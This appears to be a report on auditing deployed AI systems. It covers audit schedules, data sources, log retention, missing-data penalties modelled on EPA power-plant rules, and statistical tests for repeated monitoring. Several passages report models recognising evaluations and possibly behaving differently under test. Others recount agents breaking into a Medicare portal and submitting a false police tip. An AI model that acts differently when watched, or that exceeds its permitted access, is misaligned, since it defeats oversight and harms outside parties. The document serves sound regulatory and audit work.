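Ferrario also finds that the AI Act has no test of its own for whether two copies running at the same time count as the same system. The provider in the hospital example has sold its tool to twelve institutions. If each has its own settings and patients, an audit at one hospital may not apply to the other eleven. The same doubt arises when two companies host the same language model. An auditor who wants to use one result for several copies should compare their identity records and test at least a small sample from each, because copies with the same name and version may have different filters, documents or settings.

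## Deciding when to measure, where to get the data and how to treat gaps

A regulator has to decide when each new result is due. A trigger is a date or event that starts a new round of assessment. With a calendar trigger, the retailer checks its screening tool every month. With an event trigger, it checks the tool after an event such as a new model, drift in the applications, an incident or a complaint.

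### Calendar triggers and event triggers

A fault that arises at a random time goes undetected for half the interval between audits on average, and for the whole interval at worst. The table shows how many applications the retailer's tool would assess in that time, at 20,000 a month.

| Audit interval | Average wait | Applications assessed during the average wait |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 6 months | 120,000 |
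| Quarterly | 6 to 7 weeks | 30,000 |
| Monthly | About 2 weeks | 10,000 |
| Weekly | 3.5 days | 2,300 |
| Daily | 12 hours | 330 |

These figures cover only the time until the next measurement, and that measurement may not reveal the fault. Suppose the tool's rate of wrong rejections rises from 6% to 12% in the middle of June. June's sample then covers two weeks at each rate and gives about 9%, below the 10% threshold. The retailer discovers the breach only when it has July's figure, about six weeks after the fault began.

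Event triggers can be much faster. In ETSI's procedure, deploying a new model always starts an assessment, so a bad update might affect only a few hours' applications. But somebody has to notice the event, and language model providers sometimes change their models without telling customers. Nobody can detect drift without measuring the inputs, so a drift trigger needs its own regular schedule. Incidents and complaints trigger an assessment only after the harm, and rejected applicants can rarely tell that the tool made a mistake.

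Providers can also influence which events count. If only "major" updates trigger an audit, a provider has a reason to describe its updates as minor. A regulator is therefore safer requiring audits both on a fixed schedule and after specified events. Scheduled audits limit how long any fault can go unmeasured, and audits triggered by events shorten the delay for known changes.

### Different tasks need different rhythms

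Repeating every test every day would cost a lot and add little. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) proposes a method for deciding whether an AI system may stay in use, and separates four activities that need different schedules. The last column applies them to the retailer's tool.

| Activity | When | What it establishes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review | When evidence or permission to operate expires | Whether both are still current | Checking each year that the approval still fits the tool's use |
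| Monitoring | From continuously to monthly | Whether a signal has crossed a limit set in advance | Counting rejections by type of job every day |
| Challenge | From monthly to yearly | Whether safeguards and monitors still work | Planting strong applications among the rejections to see whether reviewers catch them |
| Reassessment | After a change, incident, breach or near miss | Whether particular evidence still holds | Measuring the error rate again after the provider replaces the model |

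Monitoring cannot replace a challenge. If the retailer's alarm stopped working in March, its daily chart will look reassuring until somebody tests the alarm.

For the highest-priority systems, Srivastava suggests that software check signals daily, a person review them weekly and staff retest the safeguards monthly, with permission to operate lapsing after 90 days. For the lowest-priority systems, the software checks would be monthly, the reviews and retests would be yearly, and permission would lapse after 365 days. Priority depends on how severe the harm could be, how many people it could reach, how well the operator has tested the safeguards, how recent the evidence is and whether harm could occur before anyone detects the failure. Srivastava describes the intervals as illustrative, and nobody has yet tested whether the method improves decisions. A regulator could set separate intervals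 for checks, reviews, retests and the expiry of permission without adopting these numbers.

The method also limits how much work a change creates. Each piece of evidence lists the components it depends on and how strongly. After a minor model update, staff retest evidence that depends critically on the model, manually review evidence for which the model is merely relevant, and leave the rest alone. A major update invalidates the critical evidence, and any claim that relied on it becomes "unresolved", which Srivastava stresses does not mean safe. The method has no rule for many small changes that add up, so whoever adopts it would need to set a cumulative limit.

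Eide and Holt (2026), in *ARC-2*, propose a similar division for robots, in which lightweight signals run all the time and a full evaluation follows only when one crosses a limit. They warn against a trigger that requires several signs of trouble at once, because it would miss a robot that suddenly stopped recognising people while its other subsystems looked normal. Since many alarms from weaker signals will be false, they pair those signals with responses that take few resources.

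Eide and Holt also distinguish a change in a system's surroundings from a change in the system. When a robot's environment drifts from the conditions it was certified under, they call for a new certification or a revised scope, because the old baseline no longer applies. By the same reasoning, the retailer needed a new audit once it began hiring for the depot, even though the tool had not changed.

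### What each source of data can show

| Source | What it can show | What it misses | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating logs | Every decision, and sudden changes in their number or pattern | Whether a decision was right | The provider and the deployer |
| Random samples of real outputs | How often decisions are wrong in actual use | Rare failures, and errors that reviewers share | The deployer, unless an outsider draws the sample |
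| Repeated standard tests | Whether the system has changed | Inputs outside the test set | Whoever writes and runs the tests, possibly the regulator |
| Outcomes | How decisions turned out | People the system turned away; results often come late | Mostly the deployer |
| Complaints and incident reports | Failures that nobody thought to measure | People who do not know or do not complain | The people affected, then whoever receives the report |

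These sources work best together. The log can serve as a complete list of decisions, from which the auditor can choose the applications that recruiters re-read, so that the retailer cannot pick easy ones.

A random sample of 400 applications gives a fair estimate of how often a common error occurs but is likely to miss a rare one. If a fault affects one application in 5,000, the sample has only about an 8% chance of including a case. A single complaint might reveal such a fault, for example that the tool rejects everyone whose degree certificate is in Greek. But complaints cannot show how common a fault is, because their number also depends on publicity and on how easy it is to complain.

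The retailer has outcome data only for the people it hired. To learn about the others, it could send a random 1% of rejected applicants on to recruiters. At 13,000 rejections a month, that would mean 130 extra candidates a month, which is expensive.

ETSI lists eight kinds of evidence from systems in operation, including logs, inputs and outputs, incident reports and records of changes. The list is not exhaustive, but it has no separate entry for complaints or for what later happened to the people affected. The audited company holds nearly all the listed evidence, so a regulator that wants a source the company does not control would have to add one, such as its own complaints office or test applications.

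### Why standard tests may not represent real use

A standard test uses the same inputs each time, so it is good at detecting changes in a system but poor at estimating its current error rate. A test set from January would still give the retailer an error rate of 6% in June, when the new mix of jobs had raised the real rate to 8%. The retailer could correct for this shift by weighting its results by the new mix, but no weighting can correct for inputs missing from the set, such as applications written with a new AI tool.

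Recent models also often recognise when they are being tested. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, its report of the model's test results, describes more signs that the model recognised evaluations (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, November 2026). The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) that newer Claude models more often said they were being tested.

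A model may behave differently when it recognises a test, and the test results alone cannot rule this out. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed emissions tests because the company's engineers had deliberately programmed them to detect laboratory conditions and run more cleanly. A language model might learn to do something similar without anyone intending it.

Sampling real outputs largely avoids the problem, because the auditor chooses them after the system has produced them. An auditor who needs controlled inputs can mix them with ordinary traffic, for example by submitting invented applications through the retailer's normal website. This is easier with a hiring tool, which assesses one document at a time, than with an agent, a model that uses software tools to carry out tasks by itself. A simulated workplace for an agent contains many details that can look artificial.

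Connecting an agent's tests to the real internet makes them more realistic but can harm outsiders. Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This protects the websites but may make it easier for the agent to recognise that it is being tested.

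### How long incidents take to reach an authority

Incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026 show how long it can take for an authority to learn of a failure. In June, an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from messages tabled in the Australian parliament.

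| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal and retrieves public and non-public data | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff see the email | 84 |
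| 15 September | They confirm the vulnerability | 88 |
| About 19 September | The Prime Minister's office learns of the incident | 92 |

EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) reports that the Prime Minister dated the breach to 18 June, which was still the date in the United States. The public learned of the incident on 24 September, when Coker's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026) reported the government's disclosure. Four days later, OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and acknowledged that it should have handled its response better. It had found no evidence that the agent reached patients' records.

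A similar delay occurred at Anthropic. In July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website on unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (October 2026), the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". On 9 October, Anthropic published its account of Claude's unintended actions.

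In the Medicare case, nearly two thirds of the 83 days before OpenAI's email had passed by the time its security team documented the breach. A reporting deadline would not have shortened that initial delay. The EU AI Act's 15-day limit, for example, starts only when the provider learns of the incident. The Act would not have covered this case, but OpenAI sent its email at least 29 days after learning of the breach, at least two weeks later than the Act's limit would allow. A company that never searches its logs may never find anything to report, so regulators also need to set a deadline for companies to examine their own records.

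The notice also has to reach the right person. OpenAI wrote to a general email address that staff checked once a day, and the message waited almost 36 hours (Gibson, 2026, *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches*). The AI Act adds a step, since a deployer that finds a serious incident must inform the provider before the distributor and the authorities (aai-institute, *Record keeping*). A single address with staff on duty would remove some of this delay.

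Both companies were testing or using their models internally, so an audit that covered only products released to customers would probably have missed both incidents. OpenAI found the Medicare breach by searching records of billions of evaluation and training runs, which would have been impossible if it had deleted those records after a month.

### Logs that expire before the audit

The AI Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months, which is too short for a yearly audit. If an authority begins auditing the retailer's tool on 1 December 2028 and wants to cover the previous twelve months, the logs from December 2027 to May 2028 may already be gone. Suppose 14% of rejections were wrong in those months and 6% were wrong after the provider replaced the model in June. The average for the year would be 10%, but an auditor with only the later logs would find 6%. At 13,000 rejections a month,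 the missing logs would have included nearly 11,000 wrong rejections.

If the authority takes two months to obtain the logs and has not ordered the retailer to preserve them, two more months of evidence may be lost.

Regulators can use the Act's wording to argue for longer log retention. Under the text in Mishcon's *Article 19*, providers must keep logs for a period "appropriate to the intended purpose" of the system, and a period that ends before the next scheduled audit is arguably not appropriate. But other laws, especially those on personal data, may set a different period.

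A workable rule is to keep evidence for the interval between audits plus the time an audit takes. For a yearly audit that takes three months, that is 15 months, or longer if people have more time than that to complain. ETSI requires companies to state a retention period but lets them choose it. In its example about leaked personal data, the company keeps evidence for 180 days, so the evidence behind the report of 1 August 2025 could be deleted on 28 January 2026. An auditor who came in summer 2026 could read the reported leak rate of 0.3% but not check it. In the drift example, the company keeps evidence for 365 days, which is enough for a yearly audit only if the auditor is never late.

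Longer retention also means storing more personal data about people who only applied for a job. As a compromise, the retailer could keep a random 400 applications from each month for 15 months and delete the rest after six. That would preserve 4,800 of a year's 240,000 applications, or 2%. The sample would be enough to estimate the error rate, but most applicants who complained after six months would find their own file deleted.

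### How power plants pay for missing data

Some records will go missing even under a good retention rule, because software fails and people lose files. If missing data has no consequences for a company, the company has a reason to let records go missing where the results are worst.

American regulation of power plants removes much of this incentive. Since 1993, a federal regulation called Part 75 has required coal, oil and gas plants with generators above 25 megawatts to monitor their emissions continuously. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) wrote it for a programme to reduce acid rain. According to EPA's *Plain English Guide to the Part 75 Rule* (2009), a plant in this programme must hold one allowance for every ton of sulphur dioxide it emits. Each extra ton it reports therefore costs it money.

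According to EPA (2021), plants record their emissions every hour and report them every quarter, and the agency publishes the data. EPA notes that the regulation also requires operators to test the monitors regularly, for example against gas of known concentration. If a monitor fails a test or the operator skips one, the data become invalid and count as missing.

The plant must fill each missing hour with a substitute value, which becomes less favourable to the plant as more data go missing. The steps for sulphur dioxide below come from *§ 75.33 Standard missing data procedures for SO2, NOX, and flow rate* in the eCFR, the online edition of the federal regulations. The last column applies them to an invented plant whose monitor read 300 parts per million just before the gap and 320 just after. "Recent" refers to the last 720 hours with valid data.

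| Share of hours with valid data | Length of gap | Value the plant must report | Example (parts per million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% or more | Up to 24 hours | Average of the hours before and after | 310 |
| 95% or more | Over 24 hours | That average, or the 90th percentile of recent hours if higher | 380 |
| 90% to 95% | Up to 8 hours | Average of the hours before and after | 310 |
| 90% to 95% | Over 8 hours | That average, or the 95th percentile of recent hours if higher | 410 |
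| 80% to 90% | Any | Highest recent hour | 520 |
| Below 80% | Any | Highest concentration the plant could emit | 2,000 |

If this plant's monitor works less than 80% of the time, the plant has to report 2,000 for hours in which the real figure was probably about 310, and use up allowances to match the reported figure. Gentler rules apply to plants that can show their pollution controls were working during the gap.

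EPA found that 99.4% of the data from almost 4,000 combustion units for 2015 to 2019 were measurements rather than substitute values. This shows that an industry can meet a demanding standard for complete data. It does not prove that the substitute values caused the good record, since the plants also had a legal duty to monitor.

### Where the comparison with AI holds and fails

Power plants and AI deployers both take their own measurements, and a gap in the data can hide a bad result, so a regulator could write a similar rule for the retailer. Suppose recruiters must re-read 400 randomly chosen rejections a month, and about 7% of the ones they re-read are wrong.

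| Files missing | How the rule counts them | Example | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 5% | At the same error rate as the files that recruiters read | 27 wrong of 388 read | 7.0% |
| 5% to 20% | At the worst monthly rate of the past year, here 12% | 24 wrong of 340 read, 60 missing | 7.8% |
| Over 20% | All as wrong | 21 wrong of 300 read, 100 missing | 30.3% |

The lenient first step is riskier here than at a power plant. A plant's emissions in one hour usually resemble those in the hours before and after, but neighbouring applications are almost no use for estimating a missing one. The retailer may also be able to read a file before claiming to have lost it. If 44 of the 400 rejections are wrong, the error rate is 11%, which is a breach. If ten of those 44 files go missing, 34 of the remaining 390 are wrong, and the retailer passes with a rate of 8.7% although only 2.5% of the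 files are missing.

The regulator could instead count every missing file as wrong, so that losing the ten files would still leave the rate at 11%. But this would punish honest accidents. If a tool's true rate is 8% and the retailer loses ten files at random, the reported rate rises to about 10.3%. It may be better for an outsider to copy the files on the day of the draw, so that the retailer can't lose them later.

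The financial incentive to keep complete records is also weaker for AI. A power plant pays for every ton it emits, while the retailer pays nothing for errors below its threshold. If its true error rate were 3%, the retailer could lose 28 of the 400 files and still report no more than 10%, even if the rule counted every missing file as an error. Companies with good systems would therefore have little reason to keep complete records unless the regulator also limited missing data.

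Measurement is also simpler at a power plant. A monitor measures concentration without human judgement, while recruiters can disagree about who is qualified. Part 75 was last revised in January 2008, and other emissions trading programmes have adopted its monitoring rules, according to EPA's *Part 75 Emissions Monitoring Technical Questions and Answers* (2025). AI metrics differ from one use to another and will probably need revising more often.

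For some AI systems, there is no sensible value to substitute for missing data. A plant has a highest possible concentration, but no comparable figure exists for an hour in which an agent had internet access and nobody kept a log. Srivastava's approach is more useful here because it treats the absence of a signal from something unmonitored as unresolved, never as evidence of safety. A regulator could require the company to suspend the agent's internet access until logging works again.

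### Minimum samples and unannounced dates

Without a minimum sample size, a provider could meet a monthly duty by reading ten applications. The sample size needed depends on the failure rate threshold. According to Srivastava, a test that finds no failures needs 29 cases to support a claim, at 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 10%. It needs 299 cases for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. In an invented example, a customer service agent makes no forbidden refunds in 25 attempts to provoke one. The claim that its failure rate is at most 10% remains unresolved, because the true rate could be as high as 13.7%. After 60 attempts without a failure, the upper limit is 6% and the claim passes.

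The regulator should set the minimum sample size for each group in the report before data collection starts. If too few people apply for warehouse jobs in one month, the retailer can combine that month's data with the next month's. It should not leave the entry blank or report a pass.

Unannounced dates make it harder to prepare for an audit. If the retailer knows that auditors always examine the first week of the month, it can have recruiters double-check the tool's rejections in that week only. With one audit on a random day in each month, the average time between a fault appearing and the next audit is about 18 days, slightly longer than the 15 days for audits on a fixed day. If every day had the same one-in-30 chance of an audit, regardless of when the last one took place, the average would be about 30 days.

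If the logs still exist, the authority can also audit a randomly chosen past week. Neither the retailer nor the model could have behaved differently for an audit that nobody had yet scheduled. Srivastava would also reserve part of the monitoring budget for random audits that ignore the priority ranking. Otherwise the authority might never audit the lowest-ranked systems, and nobody would discover if the ranking was wrong.

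## Judging a stream of results statistically

In ETSI's hypothetical example, a support assistant passed its July audit with a leak rate of 0.3%, below the 0.5% threshold, but the report gave no sample size.

If the scanner read 1,000 outputs and found 3 leaks, the 95% confidence interval for the true leak rate runs from about 0.06% to 0.87%, which includes the threshold. These limits come from the exact method for small counts. At a true rate of 0.87%, only 2.5% of samples of this size would contain three or fewer leaks, and at 0.06%, only 2.5% would contain three or more. An assistant exactly at the threshold would produce three or fewer leaks in about 26% of samples, so this result is weak evidence that the true rate is below the threshold.

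A regulator who only wants to know whether the rate is below 0.5% can ignore the lower end of the interval and put the whole 5% risk of error on the upper end. This gives a one-sided upper limit, which is 0.77% for 3 leaks in 1,000 outputs. If the true rate were 0.5%, each output would be clean with probability 0.995, and 600 outputs would all be clean with probability 0.995⁶⁰⁰ = 4.9%. This is less than 5%, so 600 outputs with no leaks put the upper limit just below 0.5%. With one leak, the company needs about 950 outputs to bring the limit below 0.5%, and with three leaks it needs about 1,550. If the observed rate stays at 0.3%, it needs about 3,700 outputs with 11 leaks. If the true rate were 0.5%, 3,700 outputs would contain 18 or 19 leaks on average, and 11 or fewer only about 4% of the time.

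A company should plan to check more outputs than these minimums. If the assistant's true leak rate is 0.3%, it has only a 16% chance of producing 600 clean outputs in a row, and a 57% chance of producing at most 11 leaks in 3,700. To have an 80% chance of proving compliance, the company would need to check about 6,500 outputs.

### Proving compliance and proving breach

A regulator can presume that the assistant complies until the evidence proves a breach, or presume a breach until the evidence proves compliance. The table shows how often a sample would be conclusive at the 5% level for a good assistant (true rate 0.3%) and a bad one (true rate 1%).

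| Outputs checked | Good assistant proves compliance | Bad assistant is proved in breach |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | Never | 14% of the time |
| 1,000 | 20% | 54% |
| 5,000 | 66% | 99% |

With only 200 outputs, the result depends almost entirely on who has the burden of proof. If the regulator must prove a breach, an assistant that leaks at twice the threshold rate still passes 86% of the time, and the company benefits from testing as little as possible. If the company must prove compliance, even an assistant that never leaks fails, because 200 clean outputs leave an upper limit of 1.5% on the leak rate, which is above the threshold. This gives the company a reason to collect more data.

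It seems sensible to use different presumptions for certificates and fines. A certificate is a public statement that a system is acceptable, so the company should have to show an upper limit below 0.5%. A fine should require a lower limit above 0.5%. A result that meets neither condition is unproven, and the usual response should be a larger sample.

Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, consider an auditor who chooses each test case based on earlier results, looking for a group of cases on which the system does badly. Finding such a group proves a failure, but the auditor could also miss a group that exists. Zhou and colleagues therefore separately test the claim that no failing group exists and the claim that the auditor's strategy will eventually find one. If the second claim is rejected, the system passes this audit. A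 pass is evidence about the whole system only if the auditor is good enough to find any failing group that exists. In their simulations, weak auditors often passed systems that had one.

### Why repeated checks raise false alarms

ETSI's scanner runs every week, so false alarms accumulate, as they did with the retailer's monthly samples. If each weekly test has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the weeks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95⁵², or about 93%.

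That figure is for an assistant exactly at the threshold. With 1,000 outputs a week, the test declares a breach if there are 10 or more leaks in a week. An assistant with a true rate of 0.3% has less than a 6% chance of a false alarm in a year. False alarms are most likely for systems that comply by a small margin.

Retesting a growing sample after every new output causes a similar problem. Zhou and colleagues note that someone who watches an ordinary p-value continuously is certain to reject a true hypothesis eventually. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, measured the effect of the common industry practice of running a test at the 5% level on a rolling window of recent results whenever a new result arrives. This practice gave false alarms on 75% of streams in which nothing changed. On streams with a real change, 16 of its 60 detections came before the change.

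Testing subgroups separately increases the number of tests again. If the company tests replies in ten languages separately, the chance of at least one false alarm is 40% in a single week. Over a year it runs 520 tests and can expect 26 false alarms. Pooling the languages would avoid this but could hide real failures. In Li's experiments, a monitor that pooled all topics missed a mild decline confined to one topic, even when an expensive AI judge scored 30% of the items. A monitor that tested each topic separately detected the decline with the same amount of scoring.

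### Correcting for the number of tests

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted risk by the number of tests. For an overall risk of 5% across 52 weeks, each weekly test gets 5% ÷ 52 = 0.096%. The weekly sample of 1,000 then has to contain 14 leaks instead of 10 before the company declares a breach.

The correction is easy to explain and works even when the tests are related, but it makes real breaches harder to detect. If the true rate rises to 1%, the correction cuts the chance of catching it in any one week from 54% to about 14%. With ten languages and 520 tests, the limit rises to 16 leaks for each language, and the weekly chance of detection falls to about 5%. The auditor also has to know the number of tests in advance, but nobody knows how many weeks the assistant will stay in use.

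### Adding up small excesses

The corrected weekly test ignores everything that happened in earlier weeks. Twelve leaks in one week may be chance, but twelve leaks in each of three successive weeks probably are not. A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, adds up the excesses:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − T − K)

Here xₜ is this week's number of leaks, T is the target and K is an allowance for ordinary variation. S starts at zero and never falls below it, so a long good period can't hide a later decline. The chart raises an alarm when S reaches a limit h.

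According to *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter, K is generally half the rise the user wants to detect quickly. At the threshold of 0.5%, the assistant produces 5 leaks per 1,000 outputs. To catch a rise to 9 leaks, the company would set T = 5 and K = 2, so each week the chart adds the number of leaks and subtracts 7. With h = 9, the chart might look like this.

| Week | Leaks | Calculation | Chart |
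|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0 + 5 − 7, raised to zero | 0 |
| 2 | 9 | 0 + 9 − 7 | 2 |
| 3 | 10 | 2 + 10 − 7 | 5 |
| 4 | 8 | 5 + 8 − 7 | 6 |
| 5 | 11 | 6 + 11 − 7 | 10, alarm |

No single week comes near 14 leaks, yet the chart gives an alarm in week 5.

The limit h determines how often false alarms occur. Users usually express this as the average run length, the average number of points before a false alarm. The textbook chapter gives 465 points for a standard setting, or about nine years of weekly results. That figure assumes a roughly bell-shaped distribution, which small leak counts don't have. For the chart above, using the actual distribution of counts gives about 1,270 weeks (24 years) at the threshold. The international standard *Control charts* covers counts as well as measurements and explains how to calculate run lengths.

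*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) recommends such charts, among other methods, for medical AI systems in use. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) adapts the cumulative-sum chart to models that predict probabilities. The chart raises an alarm if, for example, parts given a 10% chance of failing inspection start to fail more often than that.

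English hospitals offer a precedent for regulators. *National hospital mortality surveillance system* (Cecil, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2018) describes how Imperial College has charted deaths in 122 groups of diagnoses and procedures at every acute hospital trust since 2007. Imperial sets each chart's alert limit so that the probability of a false alarm in 12 months is 0.1%, and copies every alert to the regulator. The charts produced 860 alerts in nine and a half years. Of 154 alerts from 2011 to 2013 that the regulator pursued, 106 (69%) led the hospital to find care it could improve. In 38, the hospital thought failings might have affected patients.

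With 122 charts at each of about 150 trusts, there are some 18,000 charts. If all were active, a false alarm rate of 0.1% would produce about 18 alerts a year by chance alone, out of roughly 90. *Predicting the false alarm rate in multi‐institution mortality monitoring* (2011) therefore proposes setting the limits from the false alarm rate wanted for the whole country, taking each centre's number of cases into account. The 69% is also hard to interpret, because a careful review of patients' notes might find room for improvement even in a hospital without an alert.

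### Betting against compliance

A confidence sequence is a series of intervals that stays valid however often someone inspects the results. Its modern form comes from treating a test as a bet.

An auditor starts with a stake of €1 and bets that the assistant's leak rate is 1% rather than 0.5%. After each output, the auditor multiplies the stake by the probability of that result if the leak rate is 1%, divided by its probability if it is 0.5%. A leak multiplies the stake by 0.01 ÷ 0.005 = 2. A clean output multiplies it by 0.99 ÷ 0.995, or about 0.995.

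If the true rate is exactly 0.5%, the game is fair, because the average multiplier is 0.005 × 2 + 0.995 × (0.99 ÷ 0.995) = 0.01 + 0.99 = 1. Below 0.5%, the auditor loses money on average. In a fair game, the chance that €1 ever grows to €20 is at most one in 20, because otherwise a gambler who always stopped at €20 would profit on average. The auditor can therefore declare a breach when the stake reaches €20, with at most a 5% risk of a false alarm over the whole life of the test. For a different risk α, the threshold is 1/α euros.

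If the true rate is 1%, the logarithm of the stake grows on average by 0.01 × ln 2 + 0.99 × ln(0.99 ÷ 0.995) = 0.00194 per output. Since ln 20 is 3.0, the stake reaches 20 after roughly 1,500 outputs on average, or somewhat more because the last leak usually carries it past 20. With 3 leaks in the first 1,000 outputs, the stake would shrink to about 5 cents. With 12, it would reach €28, and the auditor could stop. The ordinary test needs only 10 leaks in 1,000, so being able to look at the results at any time requires two more leaks.

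Proving compliance requires a separate bet that the leak rate is 0.3% rather than 0.5%, because a shrinking stake in the original bet does not prove it. Each leak multiplies the stake in this separate bet by 0.6, and each clean output multiplies it by about 1.002. If the true leak rate is 0.3%, the stake takes about 6,400 outputs on average to reach 20.

To get a confidence sequence, the auditor places such bets against every possible leak rate. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) gives the general form. For each candidate rate m, one stake bets that the true rate is higher and another that it is lower:

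higher: multiply by 1 + λ(x − m) after each output
lower: multiply by 1 − λ(x − m) after each output

Here x is 1 for a leak and 0 for a clean output, and λ is the bet size. With m = 0.005 and λ = 1.005, the first line gives the same multipliers as the bet above. The auditor may change λ before each output, using only earlier results. The 95% confidence sequence contains every m for which neither stake has ever reached 40. The limit is 40 rather than 20 because each stake is allowed half of the 5% risk.

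Waudby-Smith and Ramdas developed this approach in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (2020). *On the near-optimality of betting confidence sets for bounded means* (2023) gives one reason earlier intervals did worse. A classic formula from 1963 assumes the largest possible variance, as if half of all outputs leaked. For 1,000 outputs, its margin is 4.3 percentage points, which is far too wide to test a threshold of 0.5%. The betting method adapts to the much smaller variance of rare events.

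The auditor may also choose which cases to test next. Zhou and colleagues tested this approach on a language model that extracts patients' social circumstances, such as unstable housing, from clinical notes. The model agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall, but only 58% in the worst of 28 categories. An automated auditor that started without information about which categories were weak learned to concentrate on those with low accuracy. When the auditor had this information from the start, some tests needed only about 20 observations.

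A single long bet is slow to detect a later decline. After ten good weeks at 0.3% and 1,000 outputs a week, the stake has almost vanished, and the auditor would need another 17 weeks at 1% to reach €20. Zhou and colleagues avoid this by spreading the initial stake over many possible starting dates. If the auditor divides the first euro into 52 parts and starts a new bet with one part each week, the combined bets are still a fair game. The table compares this rule with the others at the same volume.

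| Rule for declaring a breach | Chance of a false alarm in a year at exactly 0.5% | Average delay after the rate rises to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 leaks in any week | 81% | 1.8 weeks |
| 14 leaks in any week (corrected) | 4% | 7.4 weeks |
| Cumulative-sum chart reaches 9 | 4% | 3.7 weeks |
| 52 weekly bets reach €20 in total | At most 5% | About 3.7 weeks |

Leaks come in whole numbers, so the first rule's weekly risk is 3% instead of 5%, which is why it gives 81% rather than 93%. The chart and the weekly bets take about half as long as the corrected test for a similar risk. The chart is easier to show to a manager, but the bets seem better suited to a dispute because their guarantee doesn't depend on calculating a run length and holds even if the company and the regulator both watch the results every day.

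Bets can also cover subgroups. *Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing* (2026) describes earlier work on merging sequential tests into one that is still valid. The auditor could put 10 cents on each of ten languages and declare a breach in at least one of them when the total reaches €20. To declare a breach in a particular language, the auditor would still need that language's 10 cents to grow to €20.

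### When the scanner makes mistakes

All these calculations assume that the scanner's results are correct. If the scanner finds only half of all leaks, a true rate of 0.6% appears as 0.3%, and a larger sample gives a more precise estimate of 0.3% without correcting the error.

A correction from medical testing uses two properties of the scanner. Its sensitivity is the share of real leaks that it flags, and its specificity is the share of clean outputs that it leaves unflagged. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the formula:

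true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If a scanner has a sensitivity of 50% and a specificity of 100%, an observed rate of 0.3% gives an estimated true rate of 0.003 ÷ 0.5 = 0.6%. If the scanner also flags one clean output in a thousand, its specificity is 99.9% and the estimate falls to 0.002 ÷ 0.499 = 0.4%. This difference would change a breach to a pass if the limit were between 0.4% and 0.6%.

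The company has to estimate both properties by having people label some outputs. If reviewers collect 20 real leaks and the scanner flagged 10 of them, its sensitivity could be anywhere from 27% to 73%. The true leak rate could then be between 0.4% and 1.1%, however many outputs the scanner scans. At a true rate of 0.6%, reviewers would have to read over 3,000 randomly chosen outputs to find 20 leaks. The company could plant artificial leaks instead, but the scanner may detect those more easily than real ones.

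Prediction-powered inference corrects the average directly and doesn't need the two properties. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the estimate as:

true rate = scanner's rate on all outputs − average of (scanner's verdict − human verdict) on the labelled outputs

A verdict is 1 for a leak and 0 for a clean output. Suppose the scanner reads 20,000 outputs and flags 60, or 0.3%. Staff read a separate random sample of 2,000 and find 12 leaks, of which the scanner flagged 6. The scanner's verdict minus the staff's averages (6 − 12) ÷ 2,000 = −0.3%, so the corrected estimate is 0.3% + 0.3% = 0.6%. The 95% interval runs from about 0.35% to 0.85%, compared with 0.26% to 0.94% using the human labels alone. Using the scanner narrows the interval about as much as 1,600 extra human readings would, but the company still cannot tell whether its leak rate is above or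 below the threshold.

The two corrections fail under different conditions. If the company labels outputs in January and the true rate then doubles to 1.2% by June, the scanner reports 0.6%. Adding January's difference of 0.3 points gives only 0.9%. The medical formula gives the correct 1.2%, because the scanner still finds half of all leaks. But if customers start writing in a language in which the scanner finds a smaller share of leaks, the medical formula is wrong too. Labelling a new random sample each month avoids both problems.

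Human reviewers also miss leaks. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that a correction based on imperfect labels measures the scanner's agreement with the annotator, not with the truth. If reviewers notice only 80% of leaks, a true leak rate of 0.6% produces a corrected estimate of 0.48%, just under the threshold.

### When an AI model is the judge

Many companies use a language model to judge whether another model's answers are correct, polite or safe. Such a judge is a kind of scanner, so the same corrections apply. In simulations by Lee and colleagues, a judge correctly labelled 90% of correct answers and 70% of incorrect ones. Intervals based on its uncorrected labels almost never contained the true accuracy. After a correction based on 200 human labels, about 95% of the intervals contained it.

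*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) reached a similar result for comparisons between systems. Tests on raw judge scores produced false findings, while nine tests with prediction-powered corrections stayed close to their stated error rate in about 3.7 million simulated trials. The paper's software requires at least 15 human labels. That may be enough for common errors, but at a leak rate of 0.6%, 15 random outputs have a 91% chance of containing no leaks.

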